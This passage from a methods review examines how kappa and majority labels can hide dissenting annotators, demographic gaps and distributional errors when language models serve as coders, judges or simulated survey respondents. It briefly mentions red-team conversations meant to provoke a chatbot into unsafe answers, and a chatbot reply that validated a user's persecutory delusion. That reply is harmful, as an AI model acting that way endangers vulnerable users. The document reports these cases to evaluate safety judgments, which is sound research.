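| Posts the model calls offensive | Kappa with the majority label | Kappa with the fifth annotator |
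|---|---|---|
| The 200 only | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| The 200 and half of the other 100 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| All 300 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

A developer who chose the model with the highest kappa against the majority label would pick the first model. Averaging each model's kappas with all five annotators would lead to the same choice, because the average is 0.95 for the first model and 0.79 for the third. The developer would notice the fifth annotator's objections only by looking at that person's labels separately.

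The fifth annotator may be wrong about the extra 100 posts, but a developer who has only the majority labels can't see the disagreement or check who is right.

### Kappa between each annotator and the majority

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how well majority labels represent individual annotators. It used three text datasets, which annotators had labelled for hate speech, positive or negative sentiment, and six emotions, and calculated kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels on the same items.

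For joy, the majority label represented most annotators about equally well. For disgust, kappa between the annotator and the majority label was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators. For sentiment, kappa was very low for more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators.

Some of these low values may come from carelessness, or from kappa's sensitivity to rare labels, since any one emotion is probably absent from most texts. However, each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority label. With only three or four votes per text, this makes agreement look higher than it would if each annotator were compared only with the others.

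The sentiment data also included annotators' backgrounds. Average kappa with the majority label was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. Prabhakaran and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant and found no significant differences by gender or political views. The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. The significance test is also doubtful, because its published details imply about 2,390 annotators, far more than the dataset had. The study is therefore better evidence that majority labels misrepresent many individuals than that they misrepresent a particular race.

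How much an outsider can learn about such disagreements depends on what the developers publish. The 2021 paper distinguishes four levels of detail:

- If developers publish only the combined label, nobody else can see any disagreement.
- If they publish the share of annotators who chose each label, others can find the items that divided people.
- If they publish every annotator's labels under an anonymous code, others can check whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted.
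- If they add annotators' backgrounds, others can check whether the outvoted people have something in common.

Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that developers publish individual labels, explain how they recruited annotators and add demographic details where they can do so responsibly. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for annotators' demographics, which makes this information easier to find and compare.

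### DICES and GRASP

Three to five annotators per item are too few to compare groups, so Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the part designed to compare demographic groups, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers recruited similar numbers of people from several age and ethnic groups, rather than a sample that matched the population.

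Each rater answered 16 questions about possible harms, such as dangerous advice, unfair bias and misinformation. A single "yes" made that person's overall rating "unsafe". The researchers then excluded 19 raters who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. Of the ratings from the other 104 people, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Safety experts had also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" on 30% of all the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. A chatbot developer could therefore get very different results depending on which label served as the reference.

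Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, used these ratings to test whether people in the same group judge alike. Their framework has three main measures:

- In-group cohesion is the agreement beyond chance between members of a group. The main version is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus observed disagreement divided by chance disagreement. It generalises Scott's pi to any number of raters.
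- Cross-group cohesion is a similar measure for pairs made up of one person inside the group and one outside it.
- The group association index is in-group cohesion divided by cross-group cohesion.

An index above 1 means members agree with each other more than with outsiders, and an index below 1 means the opposite. An index near 1 means membership makes little difference. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic details among the raters and recalculated the measures.

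| Group | Raters | In-group cohesion | Cross-group cohesion | Group association index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| All White raters | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
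| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Gender alone made no significant difference, but White men had an unusually high index and White women had a low one. As in Gender Shades, the pattern appeared only when researchers combined race with gender. However, there were only nine White men, and of the indexes for combinations of race and gender, only theirs stayed significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

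Majority voting doesn't necessarily override a group with a high index. White men rated conversations "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", and "safe" was also the most common rating overall, so their shared view often matched the majority. A low index can make a group hard to represent. Asian women agreed so little with each other that an average of their ratings might describe few of them.

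The groups that matter also vary with the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the same measures to offensive posts rated by more than 4,000 people in eight world regions. Most regions had an index clearly above 1, including North America (1.31) and sub-Saharan Africa (1.36), and age mattered too. Developers can use such results to decide whom to recruit, but they can't use the index to separate disagreements worth preserving from those caused by poor training or unclear instructions.

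### Language models as coders

Social scientists often sort answers to open survey and interview questions into themes, a process they call coding. Many now use language models for this. A model can agree closely with human coders and still distort the results, because most themes are absent from most answers.

*High Agreement, Different Stories* (Soria, 2026) tested eight models on 3,200 answers from a study of social networks in California. The models agreed with a consensus of human coders on 82% to 97% of decisions, depending on the category. But they assigned 67% more categories per answer than the humans did, and even the best model reproduced the full set of categories the humans had assigned for fewer than 60% of the answers.

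An invented example shows how these figures can occur together. Suppose coders have ten categories to choose from, and the humans assign an average of 1.5 to each answer. A model assigns the same categories plus one wrong one every time. It therefore assigns 67% more categories than the humans and never codes an answer exactly as they did. Yet only one of its ten decisions about each answer is wrong, so agreement is 90%. Kappa is 0.69, which Landis and Koch would call "substantial".

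A model can create a false difference between groups if it adds extra codes to one group's answers more often than to another's. Suppose a theme occurs in 10% of the answers from each of two equally large groups. If a model wrongly adds it to another 5% of answers from the first group and 15% from the second, the theme will seem to occur in 15% of the first group's answers and 25% of the second's. The model would still agree with the human coders on 90% of the decisions.

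Soria found lower agreement for some demographic groups. Some gaps arose because those groups' answers differed in length or clarity, or were less typical, but others remained after he accounted for such features. The models still largely preserved the overall results. Their rankings of the categories correlated with the human rankings at 0.75, and the best models found the same direction of difference between groups about 80% of the time. These results may be good enough for an overview of what people said, but a researcher who reported group differences from even the best models could expect about one in five to be in the wrong direction.

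Earlier models had similar faults. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* tested ChatGPT and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 on interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. ChatGPT was right on 90.9% of decisions, but it exaggerated the gap between secular and religious hopes. Secular hopes were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' codes and about three times as common in ChatGPT's.

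For many of the 19 codes, the language models' errors were also related to the interviewees' characteristics, such as refugee status, gender or education. Smaller models trained on the sociologists' codes were 96.9% accurate, and their errors were related to these characteristics for only one code. In that setting, human coding of part of the data helped both to train a better model and to find the bias.

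### Whose labels language models reproduce

Models that label contentious material might also agree with some annotators more than others, but the evidence is mixed. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) asked three models to label comments and emails from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. They then calculated how an annotator's gender, race and education affected the chance that a model would give the same label.

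Brown and colleagues found only small differences in how often the models agreed with different groups of annotators, and the direction varied. The models agreed slightly more with White annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but slightly more with non-White annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. How much the annotators disagreed with each other was a far better predictor of whether a model would agree with them. When they were divided about a text, a model was less likely to match any one of them. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when researchers use language models to label data.

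That conclusion is reasonable for the broad groups they studied. They report probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55, apparently on a scale where 0.5 means no difference between two groups. If so, the largest gap means that one group's odds of agreement were about 22% higher than the other's. But they combined all annotators who were not White into one group, so opposite effects for, say, Black and Asian annotators could have cancelled out.

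Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, analysed these groups separately in five datasets with about 220,000 labels for offensive or hateful language. Most differences, including those between men and women, changed direction from one dataset to another. The only difference that held in every dataset was that all three main models agreed less with Black annotators than with White ones. The correlations for GPT-4o mini are shown below.

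| Dataset | Black annotators, share of total | Correlation with Black annotators | Correlation with White annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 34% | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 9% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 7% | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 13% | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 4% | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The correlations probably exaggerate the gap. The researchers averaged each group's labels for a post, and averages of fewer ratings contain more random error. POPQUORN had six times as many White annotators as Black ones. If half the variation in a single rating were random, even a perfect model would correlate at 0.93 with the average of six people's ratings but only 0.71 with one person's rating.

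A second analysis avoided this problem by comparing the model with individual annotators. The odds of an exact match were about 7% lower for Black annotators than for White ones, and 11% lower after Alipour and colleagues adjusted for each text's difficulty, each annotator's strictness and each group's internal agreement. The models matched about 60% of labels overall, and 11% lower odds would reduce that rate to about 57%.

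The same analysis is the main evidence for the view that demographics matter little. Race, gender and dataset together explained only about 1.5% of the variation in agreement, by a standard approximate measure. Adding the other factors raised this to 21%.

However, a gap between groups can matter even when group membership explains a low percentage of the variation. If a model agreed with 65% of one group's labels and 55% of an equally large group's, group membership would explain only about 1% of the variation. If the group with 55% agreement made up a tenth of the annotators, it would explain less than half a percent. The measure weights groups by size, so, like pooled kappa, it is barely affected by what happens to a small group.

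In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) found that nine models' ratings were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. They used the POPQUORN data on the offensiveness of comments and the politeness of emails, in which Brown and colleagues had also found slightly more agreement with White annotators. The two studies therefore differ more on the size of the gap, and on whether it appears in other data, than on its direction. Sun and colleagues averaged ratings within each group, and the smaller groups' averages were noisier, which may have widened the gaps between those groups and the models.

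Asking a model to answer as a member of a group did not reliably improve its predictions of that group's labels. In Sun and colleagues' tests, mentioning ethnicity made GPT-3.5 better at predicting how offensive Black annotators found a comment, but worse at predicting how polite they found an email.

Small gaps in the same direction can also add up. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models' legal judgments with people's. Clear demographic differences were rare on individual questions, but when the researchers combined all the questions and models, they found statistically detectable differences for every demographic characteristic they tested.

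Overall, these studies give little reason to expect a large, general bias towards majority groups, but more reason to check particular groups, above all Black annotators of offensive language. The 2025 studies used models that are now old, so their results may not hold for current ones.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers, for example by choosing the better of two or checking an answer for safety problems. To test such a model, they usually have people label a sample of the answers and measure how closely its labels match theirs. Kappa is one of the standard measures. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 in ten medical studies that reported it.

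An AI judge's kappa on one task may not carry over to another. In one study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which contains questions with objectively correct answers.

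Norman and colleagues warn that many developers report only the share of matching verdicts. On MT-Bench, judges that matched human verdicts about 85% of the time had kappas of only about 0.48. The paper attributes the difference to chance agreement, which can't fully explain it. People could prefer the first answer, prefer the second or call a tie, and the paper describes these three labels as balanced. Chance agreement would then be about a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78.

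The 85% also left out every pair that people had called a tie, while kappa included them. The judges therefore probably handled ties much worse than other pairs, which the 85% did not show.

Skewed labels can also produce a low kappa, as in the prevalence paradox. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) had three models label the treatment advice in other models' answers. Their average kappa was 0.118. In one category, the three models agreed on most answers, but only because they nearly always chose the label "false".

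*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges gave the same safety verdicts after translation into other languages. On answers about topics such as financial advice, one judge, Command-A, gave matching verdicts across six languages 98.67% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09. Because few verdicts differed from the usual one, the test gave little evidence that the judge could identify the same exceptions in each language.

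Some researchers respond by replacing kappa with PABAK and AC1, which stay high when labels are skewed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) does this for two people who checked whether 200 pairs of answers were equivalent. They agreed on 92% of the pairs, for a PABAK of 0.84 and an AC1 of 0.92. But they both chose "equivalent" for 183 pairs and both chose another label for only one. If all 16 disagreements were about whether a pair was equivalent, kappa would be at most about 0.10. The high coefficients are fair evidence that most pairs were equivalent, but they don't show that the two people could agree on which ones weren't.

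### Weak criteria behind a good average

Many judges assess several qualities at once, and a single overall kappa can hide one that they assess badly. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots answer people who show signs of psychosis. They turned 16 clinical case descriptions into messages a patient might write and collected replies from four models. In one case, the user believed that hostile forces were after him, and Llama advised him to create a protective barrier.

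Two people checked the 64 replies against seven criteria that the researchers had developed with clinicians, such as whether a reply validated a delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Their kappa was 0.80, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers then compared this consensus with the labels from three AI judges and from a "jury" that took the judges' majority vote.

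| Judge | Overall kappa with the human consensus |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.75 |
| Qwen | 0.68 |
| Kimi | 0.56 |
| Jury of all three | 0.74 |

Kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across the individual criteria and judges. The jury's kappa was 0.97 for identifying replies that failed to recommend professional help, but only 0.34 for identifying replies that embellished a delusion, the fault on which it agreed least with the human raters. Someone who relied on the overall figure of 0.74 might overestimate how well the jury detects replies like the one about the protective barrier.

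Pooling may also have raised the overall figure if some faults are much more common than others. The figures for single criteria avoid this problem but are imprecise because each comes from only 64 replies. If a judge matched the consensus on 80% of replies and chance agreement was 70%, kappa would be 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.66.

### Agreement by annotator group

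Validations of AI judges now often break agreement down, but usually by features of the material rather than by the backgrounds of the annotators. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, reports kappas from 0.63 for Gujarati to 0.69 for Hindi, and from 0.56 to 0.71 for different kinds of content. Its kappa of 0.61 for content about gender and caste discrimination doesn't show whether the judge agreed equally well with women and men, or with people of different castes.

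Validation often involves too few annotators for such a comparison. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) tests whether models favour privileged or marginalised people. It compared its AI judge with only one human annotator, finding a kappa of 0.978 on 720 items and near-perfect agreement in all six subject areas. The psychosis study had two human raters, neither with clinical training. In both studies, annotators from other backgrounds might have labelled the same answers differently.

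*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports agreement for each of six annotators, as well as an overall kappa of 0.71. A developer could use the individual figures to see whether the judge consistently disagreed with one person. However, each annotator labelled only 30 answers, and six people can't represent several demographic groups.

Other validations again use the majority vote. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.48 between a judge that assessed suggestions for improving software and the majority of human votes. The average kappa between two experts was 0.724, so the researchers describe the judge as reaching 67% of human agreement. This figure probably overstates how close the judge comes to human agreement, because a majority vote contains less random error than one person's answers. An individual expert would usually agree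 better with the majority of the others than with a single colleague. The majority vote also removes dissenting views, so the judge's score cannot reflect them.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tests this more directly by comparing judges with the distribution of labels in each annotator group instead of with one majority label. It found biases both when the judges had no demographic information and when the prompt described a particular group. It also compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests, and identified this tuning as one source of the bias that appeared when the prompt described a group.

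Developers could run a simpler check on data such as DICES by calculating a judge's kappa with each of the 104 raters and comparing the group averages. They would also need to compare the groups' label frequencies, which affect kappa. For a group as divided as the Asian women in that dataset, they should also look at the individual kappas, since the judge might agree well with some members and hardly at all with others.

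## Simulated survey respondents, 2022 to 2026

Some researchers use language models to predict how people would answer a survey. They describe a real respondent to a model, ask it a question the respondent has already answered, and compare the two answers. Kappa suits this comparison because the model and the person each give one answer per question. But most surveys are meant to measure how many people hold each opinion, and a model can agree with many individuals while never predicting an unpopular opinion.

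### GPT-3 and political independents

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced this method as "silicon sampling". They turned each respondent's details from the American National Election Studies, a survey of voters, into a short first-person profile. Each profile gave the person's race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and a few other characteristics, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". They recorded how likely GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was to continue with each candidate's name, and counted a probability above 0.5 for the Republican as a predicted Republican vote.

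GPT-3's average probability of a Republican vote was 39.1% in 2012, 43.2% in 2016 and 47.2% in 2020, while the respondents' actual Republican shares were 40.4%, 47.7% and 41.2%. Argyle and colleagues concluded that a suitably prompted model can reproduce the opinions of many groups. They support this with raw agreement and a type of correlation in the main text, and add kappa in the appendix.

| Group | 2012: agreement | 2012: kappa | 2016: agreement | 2016: kappa | 2020: agreement | 2020: kappa |
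|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 85% | 0.69 | 87% | 0.73 | 89% | 0.77 |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 0.93 | 97% | 0.95 | 97% | 0.95 |
| Independents | 59% | 0.16 | 62% | 0.25 | 53% | 0.02 |
| Black respondents | 97% | 0.31 | 96% | 0.51 | 94% | 0.49 |

In 2020, kappa was 0.77 for the whole sample but 0.02 for independents who leaned towards neither party, so GPT-3's predictions for them were about as good as chance. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge this exception and point out that such people are the most conflicted about the two parties and the least interested in politics, so they would be hard to predict by any method. That explanation is fair, but a campaign studying undecided voters would still have learned almost nothing from the predictions.

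Strong Democrats and strong Republicans are a real case of groups with opposite majority opinions, and kappa for the two groups together was about 0.95. Argyle and colleagues mention that kappa was quite low for strong Democrats alone, because nearly all of them voted for the same candidate and GPT-3 predicted that they would. GPT-3 had learned how each party votes, but the high kappa is no evidence that it could identify the few people who voted against their party.

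The low kappas for Black respondents are largely an effect of prevalence. GPT-3 matched 97% of their 2012 votes, but the published figures imply that chance agreement was about 96%. Argyle and colleagues consider kappa unreliable in such cases. They are right to prefer the agreement rate for learning how most Black respondents voted, but the kappa of 0.31 is more informative about the few who voted Republican, most of whom GPT-3 failed to identify.

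### GPT-3.5 in six countries

Qu and Wang (2024), in *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, extended the method to six countries, using the World Values Survey and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They asked whether protecting the environment or economic growth should come first. Each profile included the person's sex, age, ethnicity, education, social class, and environmental attitudes and activities, such as donations to ecological groups. They simulated each respondent 100 times and averaged the results.

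Kappa was 0.239 for the United States, 0.024 for Japan and 0.006 for South Africa. The American figure is only "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale, and the other two indicate agreement close to chance. Qu and Wang attribute the differences mainly to culture, because kappa had a correlation of 0.97 with whether a country was Western. But this correlation comes from six countries, and they classed only the United States and Sweden as Western, so it can't separate the effect of culture from that of anything else those two have in common.

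Within the United States, kappa was higher for men, older people, university graduates, and the middle and upper classes, and higher for white respondents than for some other ethnic groups. Differences in how evenly each group's opinions were split could account for some of these gaps, but probably not all, since Qu and Wang found a consistent pattern in raw agreement, which often stays high when one answer dominates.

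In a further test on Americans who had chosen one of the two priorities, kappa was 0.27 when the profiles included the environmental details. Without them, agreement was 38% and kappa was exactly 0, probably because the model gave everyone the same answer. For party choice, kappa was 0.31 when the profile included the person's position on a left-right scale and 0.15 when it didn't. The model also overpredicted liberal votes by 16 percentage points but underpredicted the pro-environment answer by six points, so a single label such as "liberal bias" would misdescribe its errors.

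### Measures of distributional fit

Kappa cannot reveal whether the predicted answers are too uniform or whether some opinions are missing. Researchers therefore add measures that compare the spread of predicted and real answers:

- Error by group is the average distance between predicted and real answers, calculated separately for each group.
- The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average number of steps by which the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the real distribution.
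- The variance ratio is the variance of the predicted answers divided by the variance of the real ones. A value below 1 means that the predictions are too alike.
- Excess variance explained by identity measures whether a model exaggerates the link between people's group and their opinions.

Suppose 20% of people disagree with a statement, 60% are neutral and 20% agree, but a model predicts that everyone is neutral. To match the real distribution, 40% of the predictions would have to move by one step, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.4. The variance ratio is 0. The average predicted answer is correct, although the model never predicts either minority opinion.

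The last measure on the list starts from the share of variation in answers that group membership explains:

share explained = variance between group averages / total variance

excess variance explained = share explained in the predictions − share explained in the real answers

Two models from the section on pooling illustrate how these measures differ. Two groups of 500 had opposite majority opinions, each held by 90% of the group. One model predicted everyone's answer from their group alone, and the other predicted the right number of dissenters but picked them at random.

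| Measure | Group alone | Random dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled kappa | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Kappa within each group | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wasserstein distance, both groups together | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wasserstein distance within each group | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Variance ratio, both groups together | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Excess variance explained by group | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The first model has a perfect overall distribution, although it has removed all dissent. The distributions within each group and the excess variance both reveal this. The second model is perfect on every distributional measure, but its answers don't identify which respondents dissent. Researchers could use it to estimate percentages, but not to learn who holds which opinion.

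A group's answers can also resemble a model's simply because both are spread almost evenly across the options. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models 25 questions from an American census survey, mostly without describing a respondent. The models tended to choose particular answer labels, such as "A". When the researchers shuffled the options to correct for this, the models' answers were spread almost evenly across them, whatever the question.

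A model that gives each answer equally often will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. If 55% of one group and 85% of another say "yes", the model is five percentage points from the first group and 35 from the second, though it has learned nothing about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this pattern explained apparent differences in how well models matched demographic groups on several surveys. Their result undermines claims that a model favours a group when the only evidence is that their answers are similar. It applies less directly to models that receive a profile of each respondent.

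### Missing and exaggerated opinions on vaccines

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) combined kappa with most of these distributional checks. It used the answers of 340 people in the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They had rated their agreement that vaccines are safe on a five-point scale, and their confidence in the federal government's oversight of Covid-19 vaccine safety on a three-point scale.

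GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash received each person's sex, age, education, income, religion and party. Each model answered each question ten times for each person, and the researchers kept its most common answer. For comparison, they fitted an ordinary regression model to the same six characteristics and tested it on people whose data had not been used to fit it. No language model clearly beat the regression on quadratic weighted kappa for either question, and in four of the six comparisons the language model was clearly worse.

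The distributions of answers on vaccine safety differed more than the kappas would suggest. Among the respondents, 70% agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% were neutral and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree, about eight times the real share.

| Model | Predicted neutral (real share 26%) | Wasserstein distance | Variance ratio | Average error, Democrats | Average error, Republicans |
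|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 0.56 | 1.64 | 0.60 | 1.62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.23 |

The regression's Wasserstein distance was 0.16, less than half that of the best language model. Its variance ratio was 0.71, so some loss of variance is normal when a method picks the most likely answer for each person. GPT-5.4-mini lost much more, keeping only about a quarter of the real variance.

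Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest quadratic weighted kappa of the three language models on this question, 0.32, almost the same as the regression's 0.34. But its answers were wrong by an average of 0.97 steps, compared with 0.70 for the regression, and the published figures imply a mean squared error of about 1.7, compared with 0.9. The kappas were still close because the model's predictions were too varied and too sceptical, which raised the divisor in the kappa formula by almost as large a proportion as the squared error.

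All three models made larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats. After Huang and Lee controlled for the other characteristics, each step towards the Republican end of a seven-point party scale added 0.19 to Claude Sonnet 4.6's expected error, or more than one answer category between the most committed Democrats and the most committed Republicans. On federal oversight, the differences by party were smaller, and every model's errors were largest for people aged 56 and over. Qu and Wang had found better agreement for older people, so the groups that are predicted badly may differ between models and questions.

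The neutral answers may be missing because the models infer a position from a profile even when the real person has none. Huang and Lee cite an earlier study in which most people who chose "neither agree nor disagree" turned out to have no opinion. The models did not avoid middle categories in general. On federal oversight, they placed between 56% and 86% of people in the middle category, where only 38% belonged, but that category was "only some" confidence, which is an opinion. If this explanation is right, simulated surveys may understate how many people are undecided.

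Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave nearly identical answers each time they received the same profile. Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement measure from the previous section, was at least 0.97 for both. But they repeated their errors just as reliably, so their consistency did not indicate accuracy.

### Prompt changes that raise kappa

Huang and Lee then varied the prompt, placing the person's party first, in the middle or last in the profile, and writing it either as casual text addressed to the respondent or as a formal survey record. They made four comparisons for each of three models and two questions, 24 in total.

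Weighted kappa rose in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The comparisons overlap, and only seven gains remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so the evidence is weaker than this count suggests. In eight of the 23, the mean squared error also rose. For example, if the mean squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.52 while kappa's divisor rises from 0.80 to 0.90, kappa improves from 0.38 to 0.42 even though the predictions are worse. A developer who chose prompts by kappa alone could therefore select one whose predictions are more spread out but no more accurate.

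The next table gives the changes for confidence in federal oversight. A negative change in distance means the predicted distribution moved closer to the real one.

| Model | Formal prompt: kappa | Formal prompt: distance | Formal prompt, party first: kappa | Formal prompt, party first: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.06 | −0.07 | +0.18 | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.13 | −0.01 |
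| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.04 | −0.09 | +0.07 | −0.07 |

The formal prompt moved two models' distributions closer to the real answers but moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's further away. Averaged over the three positions of party, it raised that model's kappa by 0.046 and its Wasserstein distance by 0.036. Such conflicts were uncommon. Of the 17 comparisons with a clear change in distance, 15 showed a decrease, and both increases came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on this question. The study is good evidence that kappa can rise while distributional fit worsens, but not that this usually happens.

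In a follow-up experiment, most of the gain in kappa came from presenting the profile as a list of labelled fields, and the formal wording made little difference. Huang and Lee suggest that both a list and an early position make a person's party more prominent. This could help because 70% of the Democrats but only 18% of the Republicans had a great deal of confidence in federal oversight. If that is the reason, some of the gain may come from sorting people by party, which raises pooled kappa without helping to identify the Republicans who trust the government or the Democrats who don't.

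Seemingly trivial prompt choices also changed the distributions. When Huang and Lee replaced exact incomes with income brackets in the casual prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's distribution on vaccine safety moved 0.12 further from the real one and Claude Sonnet 4.6's moved 0.13 closer, with no detectable change in kappa. The sample was small and covered two questions on one topic, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other surveys. Researchers using a prompt elsewhere would need to check both kappa and distributional fit against some real answers.

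### Exaggerated differences between groups

Vaccine attitudes are unusually partisan, but Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found similar problems across a wider range of topics. They tested four models on 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. They mainly compared the models with a demographic lookup, which predicts the most common answer among real people with similar characteristics. The figures below come from prompts that asked for one answer per person.

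| Method | Accuracy, US survey | Accuracy, 63 countries | Median excess variance explained, US survey | Median excess variance explained, 63 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic lookup | 58.9% | 38.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% | 0.05 | 0.14 |

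On the American questions, the best language models only matched the lookup, and a logistic regression reached 62.2%. On the international questions, every model was far behind. A simple table of past answers would have matched an accuracy of 58.7%, which could sound respectable if a company reported it alone.

Identity also predicted opinions much better in the models' answers than it does among real people. Political views explained about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles and 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the real variation and up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. In each of seven political categories, between 13% and 24% of real people had a great deal of confidence in banks, so the political divide in the simulated survey barely exists in reality.

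These examples are extreme, since the median excess in the table was at most 0.14, and part of even that could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues simulated only about 100 people per question, while their human figures came from the full surveys. Even if answers were unrelated to political views, seven political categories would explain, on average, about 6% of the variation among 100 people. The small sample can't account for a figure of 67%, but it makes the smaller excesses less certain.

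Asking for a single answer could also exaggerate group differences, as any method does if it predicts the most common answer for each type of person. However, the excess remained when Chen and colleagues instead asked the models for the probability of every answer. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median excess of 0.10 on both surveys. The prompt also brought the models' overall distributions much closer to the real ones, so the models had a good overall fit but still exaggerated the differences between groups.

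Companies often use surveys to decide which group to target, so the researchers checked what a company would have concluded from Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers. The simulated gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 times the real gap on the American questions and 2.5 times on the international ones. The wrong group came out as the most extreme in 50% of the American cases and 72% of the international ones. On one international question, about whether the government or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare, the simulated gap between education levels was 74 percentage points, when the real gap was less than five.

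Many critics have worried that language models make groups look too similar. Chen and colleagues found that, for opinions linked to identity, models make groups look too different. A model can do this while also losing variety within groups, and both changes increase the share of variation that identity explains. Both also remove from the output people who disagree with most of their group.

Argyle and colleagues had found no such exaggeration overall. They measured how strongly pairs of survey answers were associated, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average difference between their human and GPT-3 data was only −0.026. But they used a single American survey, and their profiles contained eleven of each person's answers, including political ones, so the result may not hold for models that receive only a few demographic details.

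### Models trained on survey answers

A model's predictions can improve for every group when researchers give it more than a demographic profile. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) used a language model to represent the text of each question in the General Social Survey. They trained additional layers on people's answers from 1972 to 2021, so that the system learned about each respondent from their other answers. In one test, they hid all answers to a question in a given year and had the system predict them.

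Kim and Lee's baseline was matrix factorization, which fills in missing answers from patterns in the remaining ones and ignores the wording of questions. Their system had a higher AUC than the baseline in all 38 subgroups they compared, including these.

| Group | Kim and Lee's system | Matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|
| White respondents | 0.836 | 0.738 |
| Black respondents | 0.819 | 0.718 |
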